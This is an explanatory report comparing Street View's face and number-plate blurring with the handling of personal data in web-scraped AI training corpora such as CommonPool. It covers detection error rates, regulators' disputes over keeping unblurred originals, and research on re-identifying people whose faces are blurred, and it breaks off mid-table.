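# Face blurring in Street View and what its record suggests for personal data in AI training corpora

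## What street-level imagery and AI training corpora have in common

Street-level imagery consists of photographs of streets that a company takes systematically and publishes as a map layer. The best-known example is Google Street View, a feature of Google Maps that lets users look around a street as if standing in it. Google makes the panoramas mostly with cameras mounted on cars. They show passers-by, whom Google does not ask for permission. Before publishing the images, Google uses software to find and blur faces and vehicle number plates. Anyone who still objects can fill in a form, and national regulators sometimes add conditions.

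Developers of AI systems also gather material about people on a very large scale without asking them. A language model or an image generator learns from a training corpus, a collection of text, images or recordings. Much of that material comes from web scraping, the automated copying of websites in bulk, and it includes names, faces, addresses and voices. As with Street View, software removes identifying details, and people who object can ask for more to be removed. Street View has used a version of this arrangement since 2008, so there is a record of how it has worked.

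### Street View from 2007 to the present

Google launched Street View in May 2007 in San Francisco, New York, Las Vegas, Miami and Denver (Chau 2007, *Introducing... Street View!*). The pictures had no automatic blurring. Peter Fleischer, then Google's global privacy counsel, defended the service in *Street View and Privacy* (2007). He argued that the cameras recorded only what anyone could see walking down a public street, and that Americans expect less privacy there than at home. A person who objected could contact Google and have the image removed. Fleischer also accepted that other countries treat privacy in public places differently, and that in some of them Google would have to make sure that no face or number plate was identifiable.

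Google began blurring faces in May 2008, with a trial on new pictures of Manhattan. It wrote in *Street View revisits Manhattan* (2008) that the work had taken a year because existing face detection could not handle so many pictures, and that it would extend the blurring to both old and new imagery. Two months later, Street View opened in France and Italy, its first countries outside the United States.

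The collection has grown ever since. In *Celebrating 15 years of Street View*, for the 2022 anniversary, Google reported over 220 billion images from 102 countries and territories. Marquardt (2024), in *3 imagery updates to Google Earth and Maps*, reported over 280 billion images on display. Google added Nepal in August 2025 and 13,000 kilometres of routes in Georgia in June 2026 (PPC Land, *Google Street View is now live in Georgia covering 13,000 km*, 2026).

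### Making a web-scraped corpus

CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image links and captions released in 2023, is a convenient example because its curators documented how they built it. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, reconstruct the sequence:

1. **Crawl.** Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, sends automated programs across the web and stores the results in a public archive. The curators used its snapshots from 2014 to 2022.
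2. **Extract.** From the archive they pulled the web address of each image, together with its alt-text, the description that a site attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. The alt-text became the caption.
3. **Filter.** They downloaded 16.8 billion images and discarded those that software flagged as sexual or toxic. A face detector recorded the position of each face it found. After the curators had also removed duplicates of the images they use to test models, 12.8 billion pairs remained.
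4. **Distribute.** The curators published a table of addresses, captions and technical details, without the pictures themselves. A script comes with it, and whoever runs the script downloads every picture afresh from its original site.
5. **Train.** A developer trains a model on the downloaded pictures and captions, and may then release the model to the public.

A person's picture can pass through this whole chain without their knowledge. For example, a photographer might post a picture of a wedding guest to advertise the business. The photographer, the company that hosts the site, Common Crawl, the curators and the developer who ran the script would all have handled the picture or its address, and the guest may have heard from none of them. A passer-by on Street View is just as uninformed, but only one company collected the image.

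### Identifiable people and detection errors

In data-protection law, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can be identifiable indirectly, without a name, and the test considers all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. A photograph of a man with a blurred face may therefore still be personal data if he is standing at his own front door, next to his own car, in the coat he wears every day. Identifying someone from data whose direct identifiers have been hidden is called re-identification. How well a blur prevents it depends on who is looking. The man's neighbour could recognise him at a glance, but a stranger would need something else to match the picture against, such as an address register or another photograph.

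Engineers measure how well the software works by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of the items a detector should find that it does find. Precision is the share of its findings that are correct. In an invented example, a set of pictures contains 1,000 identifiable faces. The detector marks 1,050 regions, of which 950 are faces and 100 are other things, such as statues and posters. Its recall is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, and its precision is 950 out of 1,050, or about 90%.

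The two kinds of error affect different people. The 100 false alarms inconvenience map users, who may find a shop sign blurred. Google remarked in *Navigating Europe's streets* (2009) that Colonel Sanders, the face on KFC's storefronts, was probably its most blurred image. The 50 misses leave 50 people's faces visible. Engineers can usually raise recall, while lowering precision, by setting the detector to blur regions it is less sure are faces, but a company that wants legible streets has a reason to blur less than passers-by would like.

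Even at 95% recall, a collection with 100 million identifiable faces would leave 5 million of them unblurred. Recall per face also differs from protection per person, because the same person can appear in several images. If someone appears in three successive panoramas and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one clear picture is about 14%. The real chance is probably lower, because a face that is hard to detect in one frame tends to be hard to detect in the next, so the misses are concentrated on the same people.

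The remaining term is opt-out, a rule that lets a collector use data unless the person objects. An opt-in rule requires the collector to get agreement first. An opt-out helps only people who know that the data exists, can find it and take the trouble to ask. Street View's pictures are arranged by place, so most people can look up their own home fairly easily. A table of 12.8 billion web addresses has no comparable order that would help people find their data. For this reason, Hong and colleagues think the opt-out tools for web datasets fall short of meaningful consent.

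### Where a privacy control can act

Google's process and the corpus-builder's process both offer four moments at which someone can step in to protect the person in the picture.

| Moment | Street View | Web-scraped corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Before capture | Google chooses the routes and announces where its cars will drive | Site hosts can ask crawlers to stay away; the person in the picture usually has no say |
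| On the stored original | Google holds the unblurred panoramas and can delete them | The original stays on its website, and the archive and each developer hold further material |
| At publication | Google blurs faces and plates before a panorama goes live | The curator filters the table and can supply a blurring tool for others to use |
| After a complaint | Google blurs more of the picture | The curator or distributor can delete a row from the table |

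The main control on Street View before capture has been public notice. The Article 29 Working Party, the committee that then brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, pressed Google to announce its drives in advance. Google agreed but warned that weather, light and traffic made exact times hard to promise, according to Out-Law News' *Google to delete Street View source images at privacy watchdogs' request*. The practice continued in 2026, when the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority, told residents in *Right to object* that the cars would return on 6 May and pointed them to Google's list of the areas it was mapping. Such notice lets people stay indoors or move the car, but gives them no power to refuse to be photographed.

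The nearest equivalent on the web is robots.txt, a file in which a site's host tells crawlers what they may copy. It has no legal force, and it expresses the wishes of the host, who may care little about the people in the pictures. Common Crawl honours these files, but many hosts did not begin to restrict AI scraping until 2023, after the last snapshot used in CommonPool. Hong and colleagues report that the download script does not check a site's current file, although it does heed "do not crawl" tags on individual images.

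Google and the regulators disagreed over how long Google could keep the unblurred panoramas after publication. Google said it needed them to correct mistaken blurs and to train its detector. Boulton (2010), in *EU Wants Google Street View Image Retention Cut to Six Months*, describes a letter in which Alex Türk, chairman of the Working Party, called a year's retention disproportionate. The Working Party had seen very few mistaken blurs in newly launched areas, so six months seemed long enough to fix them. Google kept to 12 months from the date of publication, and for that year it still had clear copies of images whose blurring no viewer could reverse.

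The curators of a web corpus cannot make a comparable bargain, because they do not own the originals. The unblurred picture of the wedding guest stays on the photographer's site whatever the curators do. CommonPool's script blurs detected faces by default, but it does so on the developer's computer after the download, and the developer can turn the blurring off.

Responsibility for complaints about training data is similarly dispersed. A Street View user can click "Report a problem" to ask the company that took the picture to blur a face, a whole body, a car or a house. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B, an earlier dataset built in much the same way as CommonPool. A member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset contained only links. This was accurate about where the files were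 stored, but it left the person to pursue the website while the links remained in circulation.

### Copies and models

One structural difference that limits the comparison is the number of holders. Street View has one publisher and one live copy of each panorama. When Google accepts a blurring request, it blurs all copies of the published image, so everyone who visits afterwards sees the blurred version. Coverage is less complete for images that users contribute, because Google blurs the panoramas it builds from their 360-degree videos but does not automatically blur their still pictures. CommonPool and its smaller sister datasets, by contrast, had been downloaded 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues wrote. That figure overstates the number of holders, since one team may download many times, but deleting a row from the published dataset does not change copies already made. Nobody can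 say with confidence who holds those copies, because companies often do not disclose what they train on.

The other difference is what the pictures are for. Google publishes panoramas for people to look at, and the danger to a passer-by is that a viewer recognises them. A developer uses a corpus to train a model, adjusting its millions or billions of numerical settings slightly with each batch of examples, and usually no human looks at the pictures. One danger here is memorisation, in which a model retains specific training examples in a form it can reproduce. Researchers have prompted image generators, including Stable Diffusion, with captions from the training data and obtained near-copies of the original pictures. Blurring may keep a face out of the model, but it doesn't remove a caption that names the person.

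This second contrast is weaker now than it was a few years ago. Google says in its current Street View policy that it uses the imagery to train its generative models and to prompt them, which means giving a finished model a picture to work from. These models include the ones behind the Gemini chatbot and the video generator Veo. In May 2026 the company connected Street View to Genie, a model that generates explorable virtual worlds, so that subscribers could start from a real place in the United States (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*). Street View is therefore a training corpus as well as a map, though it has a single owner.

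Google applies a further filter to Street View pictures that it uses as prompts. The filter can remove whole bodies and vehicles, which suggests that the company does not consider blurred faces and plates sufficient there. After a new blur request, Google stops using the picture as a prompt, but AI-generated images that already exist are not affected. The policy contains no similar promise about models that Google has already trained. An objection made after training may therefore come too late, even when one company controls every copy of the photograph.

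### Protection or permission

The Street View record could support two different lessons for AI. Blurring may have protected people by hiding most faces well enough that being photographed by a passing car did them little harm. Or its main effect may have been to make mass collection acceptable, by giving regulators and the public a reason to stop objecting to the cameras.

Google's statements from the time do not settle why it blurred faces. A spokeswoman told the news agency AFP in May 2008 that the motive was not to reduce complaints, and that the purpose of Street View was to show buildings and locations (Business Recorder, *Google blurs faces in street view map pictures*, 2008). But Fleischer had written eight months earlier that some countries would require unidentifiable faces, and The Register's *Google trials Street View face-blurring tech* called the move timely because the camera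 cars were reportedly already at work in European cities. Whatever the motive, a safeguard that a company adopts to enter a market can still protect people.

Judging whether blurring protected people would take better evidence of how many faces the software missed, whether anyone could recognise the people it did blur, and what happened to those who complained. Judging whether it won acceptance would take better evidence of what regulators demanded once it was in place and whether Google ever had to photograph less. Blurring could have done both, but the distinction matters to AI developers because a safeguard that mainly reassures regulators would carry over quite easily to training corpora and do little for the people in the pictures.

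## How faces and number plates are found and blurred

*Large-Scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View* (Frome, Cheung and colleagues, 2009) provides the best evidence of how many faces Street View's software missed. Published more than a year after Google began blurring, it describes the system and its error rates. The Google engineers who built the system wrote the paper and tested the software on Google's own pictures, so the figures are not independent. But they are less flattering than most companies' figures, and detailed enough for a reader to redo the arithmetic.

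### From candidate to blurred region

A standard face detector of the time slid a small rectangle across a picture, scored how closely each patch resembled a face, and repeated the pass with larger and smaller rectangles to catch people nearer and further away. A large photograph contains so many patches that rare mistakes add up. If a detector examines a million patches and wrongly accepts one in 100,000, it reports ten faces that are not there. A stricter threshold reduces these false alarms but also misses more real faces. Frome and colleagues found that a leading detector used alone caught less than 78% of the identifiable faces. They did not consider face detection a solved problem, at least for a service of this size, though some others in their field did.

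Google set the primary face detector loosely, so that it flagged anything that might be a face, and removed the many false alarms afterwards. A secondary detector ran alongside it on a much stricter setting and flagged fewer regions. Its findings could overrule the rest of the system, which makes sense because a region it accepted was very probably a face.

A small neural network then scored each remaining candidate using a few measurements, including the height of the box around it, which of the car's cameras took the picture, and the colours inside the box. If the score passed a threshold, the system blurred the region. None of the measurements could identify a face by itself, but the cameras sit at a fixed height on the car and point in fixed directions, so pedestrians' heads appear at predictable sizes in predictable places. A face-like patch that fills half the frame of a camera aimed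 above the shopfronts is more likely to be a billboard. Colour helps rule out other mistakes, such as the "no entry" signs that Google admitted its software took for faces.

The same system looked for number plates, and this also produced false alarms. Google's Peter Fleischer gave the example of the software mistaking a delicatessen's phone number for a plate and blurring it, so that a customer who left a purse there cannot look up the number (ITPro, *New privacy safeguards for Google Street View*).

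Google had considered other ways to clean up the candidates, judging by a patent application it filed in March 2008, shortly before the Manhattan trial. Ioffe, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic face detection and identity masking in images, and applications thereof*, proposed testing each region for natural skin colour and blurring it more heavily the more likely its colour was to be skin. They also suggested checking regions against a database of images that raise no privacy issue, which could have kept an advertisement from being blurred. Frome was one of the inventors, but Google may never have used these steps. Any filter that relies on colour may work better for some skin tones than for others, and a single recall figure for all faces would not reveal the difference.

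### Irreversible and visible

Frome and colleagues wanted the system to hide each chosen region irreversibly, because anyone can copy a published picture and work on it later with better tools than exist today. An ordinary blur does not guarantee that the original can't be recovered.

The usual method is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A neighbour at distance *d* gets a weight proportional to exp(−*d*²/2σ²), so nearby pixels count most, and a larger σ spreads the blur further. The blur weakens fine detail much more than coarse detail. With σ at 5 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels keeps about 0.7% of its contrast, while one that repeats every 40 pixels keeps about 73%. Someone who guesses σ can partly reverse the blur by amplifying what it weakened. Most of the fine detail can't be recovered, because restoring the 10-pixel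 pattern means multiplying it by about 140, which also multiplies the rounding errors in the stored picture. The broad pattern of light and dark across a large face is much easier to restore.

Google's engineers dealt with this by combining random noise with a strong blur (one with a large σ). The large σ removes most of the broad pattern too, and nobody can subtract the noise without knowing its random values. The system then blended the edges of the region into the surrounding picture.

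Frome and colleagues also wanted viewers to be able to see that Google had altered the picture, which ruled out replacing a face with a clean substitute. But the inventors in the earlier patent application thought solid blocks and mosaics spoiled the picture. They preferred to make a face look as if the person had moved during the exposure, or to replace it with another face turned the same way. The claims that the US patent office granted in 2013 cover doing both, one after the other.

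Replacing each face with a realistic invented one would look better on the map, but a visible blur lets people check whether Google has covered their face and complain if it hasn't. With a convincing substitute, viewers could not tell a protected face from an unprotected one unless they recognised it, and they might believe that a person who never existed had stood on that corner. A visible blur is also good publicity for Google, because users can see that the company has taken some care.

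### Errors per face and errors per image

Frome and colleagues ran their main test on 29,106 images from cities, in which they counted 1,614 identifiable faces. The system sufficiently blurred 89.0% of these but failed to do so for about 178, or one in nine.

Because one image can contain several faces, the 178 missed faces appear in at most 178 images, or 0.6% of the 29,106. Google could have accurately reported either that it protected 89% of faces or that more than 99% of its images showed no identifiable face it had missed. The two figures differ only because the first is a share of faces and the second is a share of images.

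| What is counted | With blurring | With the software switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable faces left clear | 178 of 1,614 (11%) | 1,614 of 1,614 (100%) |
| Images with a clear identifiable face, at most | 178 of 29,106 (0.6%) | 1,614 of 29,106 (5.5%) |

The right-hand column shows that the rate per image is a weak measure of how well the blurring works. Most of the pictures contained no identifiable face, so at least 94.5% would have passed without any blurring. A company could also raise its rate per image without improving its software by photographing more empty country roads. Pictures without faces don't affect the rate per face, but that rate also depends on whether the test pictures resemble the rest of the collection.

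A regulator who opens pictures at random will find a clear face in fewer than one in 160, but the chance that Google failed to blur a given passer-by's face is one in nine. Any numerical limit on errors, such as the 1% that Switzerland's highest court later tolerated, is therefore much more lenient if it applies to images than if it applies to faces. A billion images with the same mix of faces would contain about 6 million clear ones, even though more than 99% of the images would have none.

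The 89% depends on a second choice, about which faces to count. Frome and colleagues counted only identifiable faces, leaving out people too distant or turned too far away to recognise. This is reasonable, since blurring a head a few pixels wide protects nobody, but someone has to decide which faces are identifiable. On a separate, easier set of campus pictures, the system blurred 90.7% of faces. Raters scored how easily someone could identify each face, from zero to four. Of the faces the system missed there, 42% scored one and 32% scored two. Most misses were therefore marginal cases, and the plain count exaggerates the harm. Still, up to a quarter may have been quite easy to recognise, and a colleague might recognise a face that a stranger scored low.

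The gap between the two sets is small. With 1,614 faces, chance alone could move the city figure by about 1.5 percentage points either way, and by more if the misses cluster in a few crowded or badly lit scenes.

Number plates were easier to detect than faces. The system blurred 96.5% of them in the American pictures and 93.6% in the European ones, so it missed nearly twice as large a share in Europe. This is probably partly because plate designs vary between European countries, which gives a detector more kinds to learn.

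### The unblurred originals

Google must hold an unblurred image of a face before it can blur the face for publication. At first it set no date for deleting these raw images, and according to a June 2009 paper in the records of the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag (2009), a German state parliament, it intended to store them permanently.

The Article 29 Working Party asked for a time limit on keeping unblurred images. According to Out-Law News, Fleischer agreed in June 2009 that Google would keep only blurred copies in the long term, but he did not say when this would happen. In October, Google said it would permanently blur the images in its internal database within one year of publishing them. It would give priority to any picture that someone asked it to remove, even if the published version already hid the face. For countries where Street View was already running, the year began on the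 day of the announcement. Pictures of France, where the service had opened in July 2008, could therefore stay unblurred on Google's servers for about 27 months after publication.

Besides correcting blurs and training its detector, Google wanted to use the unblurred originals for its maps, for example to check street names against signs or spot "no entry" signs before sending drivers down those roads. This work did not benefit the people in the pictures, and it hardly needed clear faces because it concerned signs and streets.

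The argument about the detector is better, but it applies mainly to false alarms. A shop sign blurred by mistake can be restored only from the original, but a missed face is still clear in the published copy, where a better detector can find it years later. Engineers do need clear faces to train a detector, though a sample of the collection might have been enough.

Regulators also disagreed with Google about false alarms. Fleischer conceded in June 2009 that the software still produced lots of them. In February 2010, the Working Party's chairman, Alex Türk, asked for six months instead of twelve. According to Boulton, Türk was seeing very few false alarms by then and thought Google's improvements might be the reason. If so, Google had weakened its case for twelve months by improving the detector. Google still applied the twelve months worldwide.

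In June 2009, German officials announced that Google had given in to a demand to make people, cars and homes unidentifiable in the raw data as well (*Google bows to pressure for German Street View*, 2009). The data protection commissioner for Baden-Württemberg later explained that Google had promised to obscure faces and plates in the raw data in every case, and houses wherever a resident had objected (Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz Baden-Württemberg, *Datenschutzrechtliche Hinweise zu Google Street View*, 2012).

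That promise mattered because the one-year limit of 2009, as worded, ran from publication and so would not have applied to pictures that Google did not publish. Google's cars had driven through every district of Baden-Württemberg from 2008 and photographed all or nearly all of its municipalities. By mid-2012 Google had put only Stuttgart and Mannheim online and had no plans to add other places. In March 2011 its cars had also gone back on the road in Germany to collect pictures for Google Maps, which the company did not intend to use in Street View.

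In August 2026 Saxony-Anhalt's data protection commissioner told homeowners that Google deletes the unblurred pictures and cannot undo a blur (Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz Sachsen-Anhalt, *Neuerungen bei Google Street View*, 2026). Deletion matters more now that Google trains generative models on Street View, because once the originals are gone, any model it trains on those pictures can learn only from the blurred copies, including any faces the detector missed.

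### Detectors since 2009

Google's current policy describes its technology only as "designed to blur identifiable faces and license plates" and gives no error rate. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), which deals with Google in Germany, requires the company to ensure that nobody in Street View is recognisable by their facial features. In its *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the authority wrote that faces are blurred as a rule, and that complaints have fallen clearly since Google relaunched the service in Germany with new pictures in 2023. This is mildly reassuring, but people complain only if they find themselves, so the number of complaints is not a measure of recall.

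Of the other operators that have published detection rates, Mapillary, which builds its map from photographs uploaded by volunteers and organisations, reported the highest. According to Mapillary's *Accurate Privacy Blurring at Scale* (2018), its model detected 99.9% of identifiable faces and plates and wrongly blurred 0.078% of pixels. In a 12-megapixel photograph, that is an area of roughly 100 by 100 pixels.

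Mapillary had changed the method as well as the amount of training data. Its earlier detectors, like Google's in 2009, learned from small patches of pictures. The new model used semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel to a category such as face, plate or background. Google's engineers had supplied context through a few hand-picked measurements, whereas Mapillary's network learned it, for instance that a plate belongs on a vehicle, unlike a line of text on a road sign. Most of the training examples came from users, who had drawn 962,569 rectangles over things that needed blurring. Mapillary's annotators added about 124,000 faces and plates.

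Mapillary's miss rate of one in 1,000 is about a hundredth of Google's rate for faces in 2009, but it deserves some caution. Mapillary published the figure while advertising its service to organisations with imagery to process, weeks before the General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Its later post, *Protecting Privacy in the World of Better Maps*, repeats the figure and describes a test on 2,000 of the company's own images. If those images were as crowded as the ones its annotators had worked on, they contained about 9,000 faces and plates. The rate would then rest on around nine misses, and a few more or fewer would change it noticeably.

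In the same post, Mapillary described its accuracy as on a par with Google's, but acknowledged that the comparison was indirect because Google had tested its own algorithms on its own pictures. The claim suggests that Google had improved far beyond 89%, but it rests on Mapillary's reading of Google's internal test.

*LiDAR-assisted Large-scale Privacy Protection in Street-view Cycloramas* (Sebastian, Boom and colleagues, 2019) compared the detection system then used by Cyclomedia, a Dutch company that sells street panoramas, with several possible replacements. The team, from Cyclomedia and Eindhoven University of Technology, had about 3,000 panoramas from the Netherlands, the United States and Germany, containing 50,000 faces and plates, and held back 30% of the panoramas for testing. The existing system ran five face detectors and three plate detectors over each picture at 50 sizes, and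 found at most 57.8% of the faces.

Cyclomedia was about to move from 100-megapixel to 250-megapixel cameras, and the researchers needed a detector that would not raise processing costs. They used laser distance measurements to locate the ground and searched only the band where people and cars could be, about 31% of each panorama. The table shows the cost of each option per panorama, relative to what Cyclomedia was paying with its old cameras. The researchers assumed that a graphics processor costs six times as much to run as an ordinary one.

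| Detector | Relative cost | Faces found, at most | Plates found, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system, old cameras | 1.0 | 57.8% | 75.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, smaller network | 0.6 | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| R-FCN | 1.3 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, largest network | 10.9 | 88.7% | 95.3% |

Sebastian and colleagues considered the two cheaper replacements workable. R-FCN costs roughly twice as much as the cheapest and cuts the share of missed faces from about 20% to 13%. The largest network costs over eight times as much as R-FCN and lowers that share by less than two more percentage points. When a company chooses its budget, it in effect decides how many faces it will miss, and people in the street have no say.

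These percentages are not directly comparable with Google's. The panoramas held about 17 marked faces and plates each, probably including many too small to recognise, while Frome and colleagues counted only identifiable faces. Even so, the percentages cast doubt on an undated German leaflet in which CycloMedia told residents that automatic pixelation ensured that people in its pictures could not be recognised. With recall below 60%, that could be true only if nearly all the missed faces were unrecognisable anyway or staff caught them by hand.

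Panoramax, a street-imagery project that began in France, uses cquest's *sgblur*, an open program that anyone can download and test on their own pictures. The program rewrites only the blurred parts of an image file and leaves the rest exactly as the camera stored it.

Good detectors still miss some faces in pictures taken from cars. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) compares a new tool, FM-Anonymize, with four others. The new tool protected 97.1% of the faces in the paper's own data, barely more than the 96.6% protected by deface, a free program. On PP4AV, a public set of driving images, FM-Anonymize protected 97.8%.

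Another tool in that comparison, UrbanAnonymizer, found 99.1% of the faces in PP4AV but protected only about 82% of them. The researchers counted a face as protected only if the blur covered at least 80% of it, and UrbanAnonymizer's boxes often covered less. An operator that reports how many faces its software detects may therefore overstate how many it hides. FM-Anonymize had a similar problem with number plates. It protected only 76.1% of large plates (over 64 pixels) because it filled in the plate's slanted shape, while the scoring used an upright box whose corners stayed uncovered. Some of those failures probably came from the scoring and would not have left the plate readable.

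FM-Anonymize missed 80 faces in the PP4AV dataset. Of these, 58 were smaller than 8 pixels, which the researchers thought too small to identify anyone, and 12 belonged to people who had turned away. The tool is set to ignore very small faces. When the researchers removed that restriction, it found 37 more faces but wrongly blurred 28,199 more regions, about 760 for each additional face.

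## Recognising people whose faces are blurred

Even if Google's software found every face and blurred it beyond recovery, the pictures would still show people's build, posture, hair and clothes, their companions, and the car or front door beside them. Street View also gives the address and the month and year of the picture. Some viewers can identify a person from these details.

### The policeman in Bragado

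In 2017 Google photographed a policeman standing naked in his garden in Bragado, a small town in Argentina. He was behind a two-metre wall with his back to the camera, but his house number and street name were visible, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Google ordered to pay Argentine pictured naked in garden* (2025). Argentine television broadcast the picture, and it spread widely on social media.

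Face blurring could not have helped him, because the picture did not show his face. Newser's *Guy Who Was Naked in Yard Wins Street View Case* (2025) reports that he, a police officer, described himself as well known in the town. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, he complained that his house's location made him easy to identify and that neighbours and colleagues mocked him. Hiding the house number would have done little, since anyone who finds the garden on Street View has found the address. To protect him, Google would have had to blur his whole body or leave the picture out.

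A judge dismissed his claim in 2024, blaming him for walking around his garden in that state. Appeals judges reversed the decision in 2025 and awarded him about $12,500. Google argued that the wall was too low, but the judges noted that it was taller than an average person. They also reasoned that Google, by blurring faces and number plates, had shown that it knew of a duty to avoid harming third parties, and that it should have prevented this image as well. Observacom's *Argentinian court finds Google guilty of violating man's privacy* puts the award at only about $2,400 and adds that the court considered mass photography of towns inherently risky, even when it is legal.

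### Acquaintances and strangers

People who knew the policeman could recognise him from only the address and the outline of a man, whereas a stranger would have had to find out who lived there. Switzerland's highest court also accepted that surroundings can reveal who a person is when the face is hidden.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, present a tool that changes a face enough to defeat recognition software while friends can still tell who it is. They argue that friends looking at a shared photograph rarely study the face, and rely on the rest of the picture and a rough impression of the features. A passer-by on Street View may not want acquaintances to recognise them, since a neighbour or a former partner can do more harm with the picture than a stranger in another country. Wang and colleagues exclude strangers who identify people from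 location or clothing because they expect such guesses to have low accuracy, but they did not measure this.

Pinsent Masons' *unblurred street view images provide mugging lead* describes a Dutch police investigation in which the victim of a mugging spotted two men on Street View, despite the blurring, and told the police. The police asked Google for the unblurred picture and used it to identify one of the men. Blurring had not stopped someone who had met the men from recognising them, but it had kept the police from identifying either man until Google supplied the original.

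### Software that works without the head

*Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) measured how well software could recognise people whose faces were hidden, as an acquaintance can. The researchers used about 40,000 Flickr photographs of some 2,000 people at events such as weddings, conferences and holidays. They gave the software about ten labelled photographs of each person they wanted to identify. It then had to name that person in a new picture, using the head, the body and the scene. The researchers hid heads with a blur modelled on YouTube's or with a solid black box.

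The table shows how often the software named the right person. The last row is the score for always guessing whoever appears most often.

| Head in the new picture | Labelled pictures from the same event | Labelled pictures from other days |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 91.5% | 47.4% |
| Blurred | 86.7% | 28.8% |
| Blacked out | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Always guessing the most frequent person | 1.0% | 4.7% |

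When the labelled pictures came from the same event, the software was still right four times in five with the head blacked out, because people wear the same clothes all day and stand in the same surroundings. When the pictures came from other days, most of these clues were missing. The software was then wrong in 85% of cases, though still about three times as accurate as the guess.

With an average of only 1.25 labelled photographs per person instead of ten, it still named 63.1% of people with blurred heads at the same event.

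Other pictures of the same person helped as well. Oh and colleagues extended the software to compare people within an album and use a confident identification in one picture to identify the same person in others. When one head was blacked out, the others were visible and the labelled pictures came from other days, this raised accuracy from 15% to 39%. Something similar could happen on Street View, where a person may appear in several successive panoramas. If Google's detector misses the face in one of them, someone could use the person's coat and the street corner to match that clear face to the blurred ones.

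Flickr albums are more like a web-scraped corpus than like Street View, because they contain many pictures of the same people on the same day, often with names attached. Google photographs most passers-by once or a few times in a single pass, and nobody labels them. The high scores in the middle column are therefore more worrying for training corpora than for Street View.

### Recognising a face through the blur

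Oh's software did twice as well with blurred heads as with blacked-out ones when the labelled pictures came from other days, so the blurred patches must have contained information that helped identify people. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, isolated that effect by using faces alone. They ran ten black-and-white portraits of each of 40 people through YouTube's blurring tool, then trained a neural network on eight blurred portraits per person and tested it on the other two.

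The network named the right person 57.75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing and 95% for a network trained and tested on clear portraits. The right name was among its top five guesses in 85.75% of cases, which would be enough for an investigator who can check five people. The researchers could not identify the blurred faces by eye. The test used only 80 portraits, so chance could have moved the 57.75% figure by about 11 percentage points either way, but it cannot explain the gap between the network and random guessing.

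Mosaics, which replace each square of the picture with its average colour, hid people's identities no better than blurring. On photographs of 530 celebrities, with squares 16 pixels wide, a neural network identified the right person 57% of the time, compared with 0.19% for guessing.

The network recognises people without restoring their faces. It works as long as blurred pictures of one person resemble each other more than they resemble blurred pictures of anyone else, which can be true even when nobody could reconstruct the original. The random noise in Google's blur may therefore protect people less than it seems to, because a network trained on many noisy examples can learn to disregard noise. YouTube's blur also varied from one frame to the next, and the network still worked. The strength of Google's blur probably matters more than its noise.

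McPherson and colleagues mention that Street View blurs faces but did not test its blur. The centred portraits they used are also much easier to work with than the small, half-turned heads of pedestrians. However, their network was simple even for 2016, and they expected a better one to score higher.

The attack also requires clear photographs of everyone the blurred person might be. The operator of a social network has such photographs of its users, but someone looking at a stranger on Street View usually doesn't have them. A longer list of candidates generally makes the task harder. On clear photographs, the network's accuracy was 95% for the 40 people and 75% for the 530 celebrities, though the two sets of photographs also differ in other ways.

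Google's inventors once proposed replacing the face with an invented one, but *HYDRO* (2026) warns that the dominant kind of face-replacement software can retain subtle traces of the original identity, which an attacker may use to reconstruct the face. *HYDRO* adds random noise to the replaced face, and in the paper's tests it was the only method of its kind that withstood the reconstruction attempts.

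### Bodies, clothes and gait

More recent work has focused on the rest of the body. Computer-vision researchers use "person re-identification" more narrowly than this report does, to mean matching a picture of someone to other pictures of the same person. A match doesn't reveal the person's name by itself, but if one of the pictures has a name attached, that name applies to the others too.

An earlier test of such matching found that blurring faces barely lowered the scores. But *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) points out that people never changed their clothes in five of the six datasets, so the clothes may have made up for the missing face. Oh's results fit that explanation, since accuracy fell steeply when the labelled pictures were taken on other days.

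Software can sometimes match pictures of the same person by clothing alone. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (2025) found that image-search software trained to find particular objects can also find particular people. Using only people's upper clothing, it scored 25.6% on a scale where 100% means that every picture of the right person ranks above all the others. The researchers then trained the software to confuse people with one another, which cut the score to 3.0%. The protection was imperfect, as the score was 6.1% when they cropped the pictures to the middle of the body.

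Faces may not be the best cue for recognising people in ordinary camera pictures. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) compared face-recognition software with whole-body matching on pictures with clearly visible faces. Whole-body matching did better, and combining the two made the results slightly worse. The people pictured wore modest dress that often covers part of the head, so the advantage may be smaller for people dressed differently.

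In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a person's appearance software must change to prevent a match. They took people from the start of 50 short videos and had matching software look for them near the end of the same videos. When the videos were unaltered, the software was right 95% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Those videos included visible faces, so the 95% figure does not show how well blurring alone would prevent matches.

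Their own tool goes much further than blurring, deleting each person and generating another in the same pose with a different age, build, skin tone and outfit. The table shows the share of successful matches afterwards, grouped by what the matching software relied on.

| Cue | Correct matches after replacement |
|---|---|
| General appearance | 24.5% |
| Body, hair and face, ignoring clothes | 19.5% |
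| Face | 4.9% |
| Gait | 42.6% |

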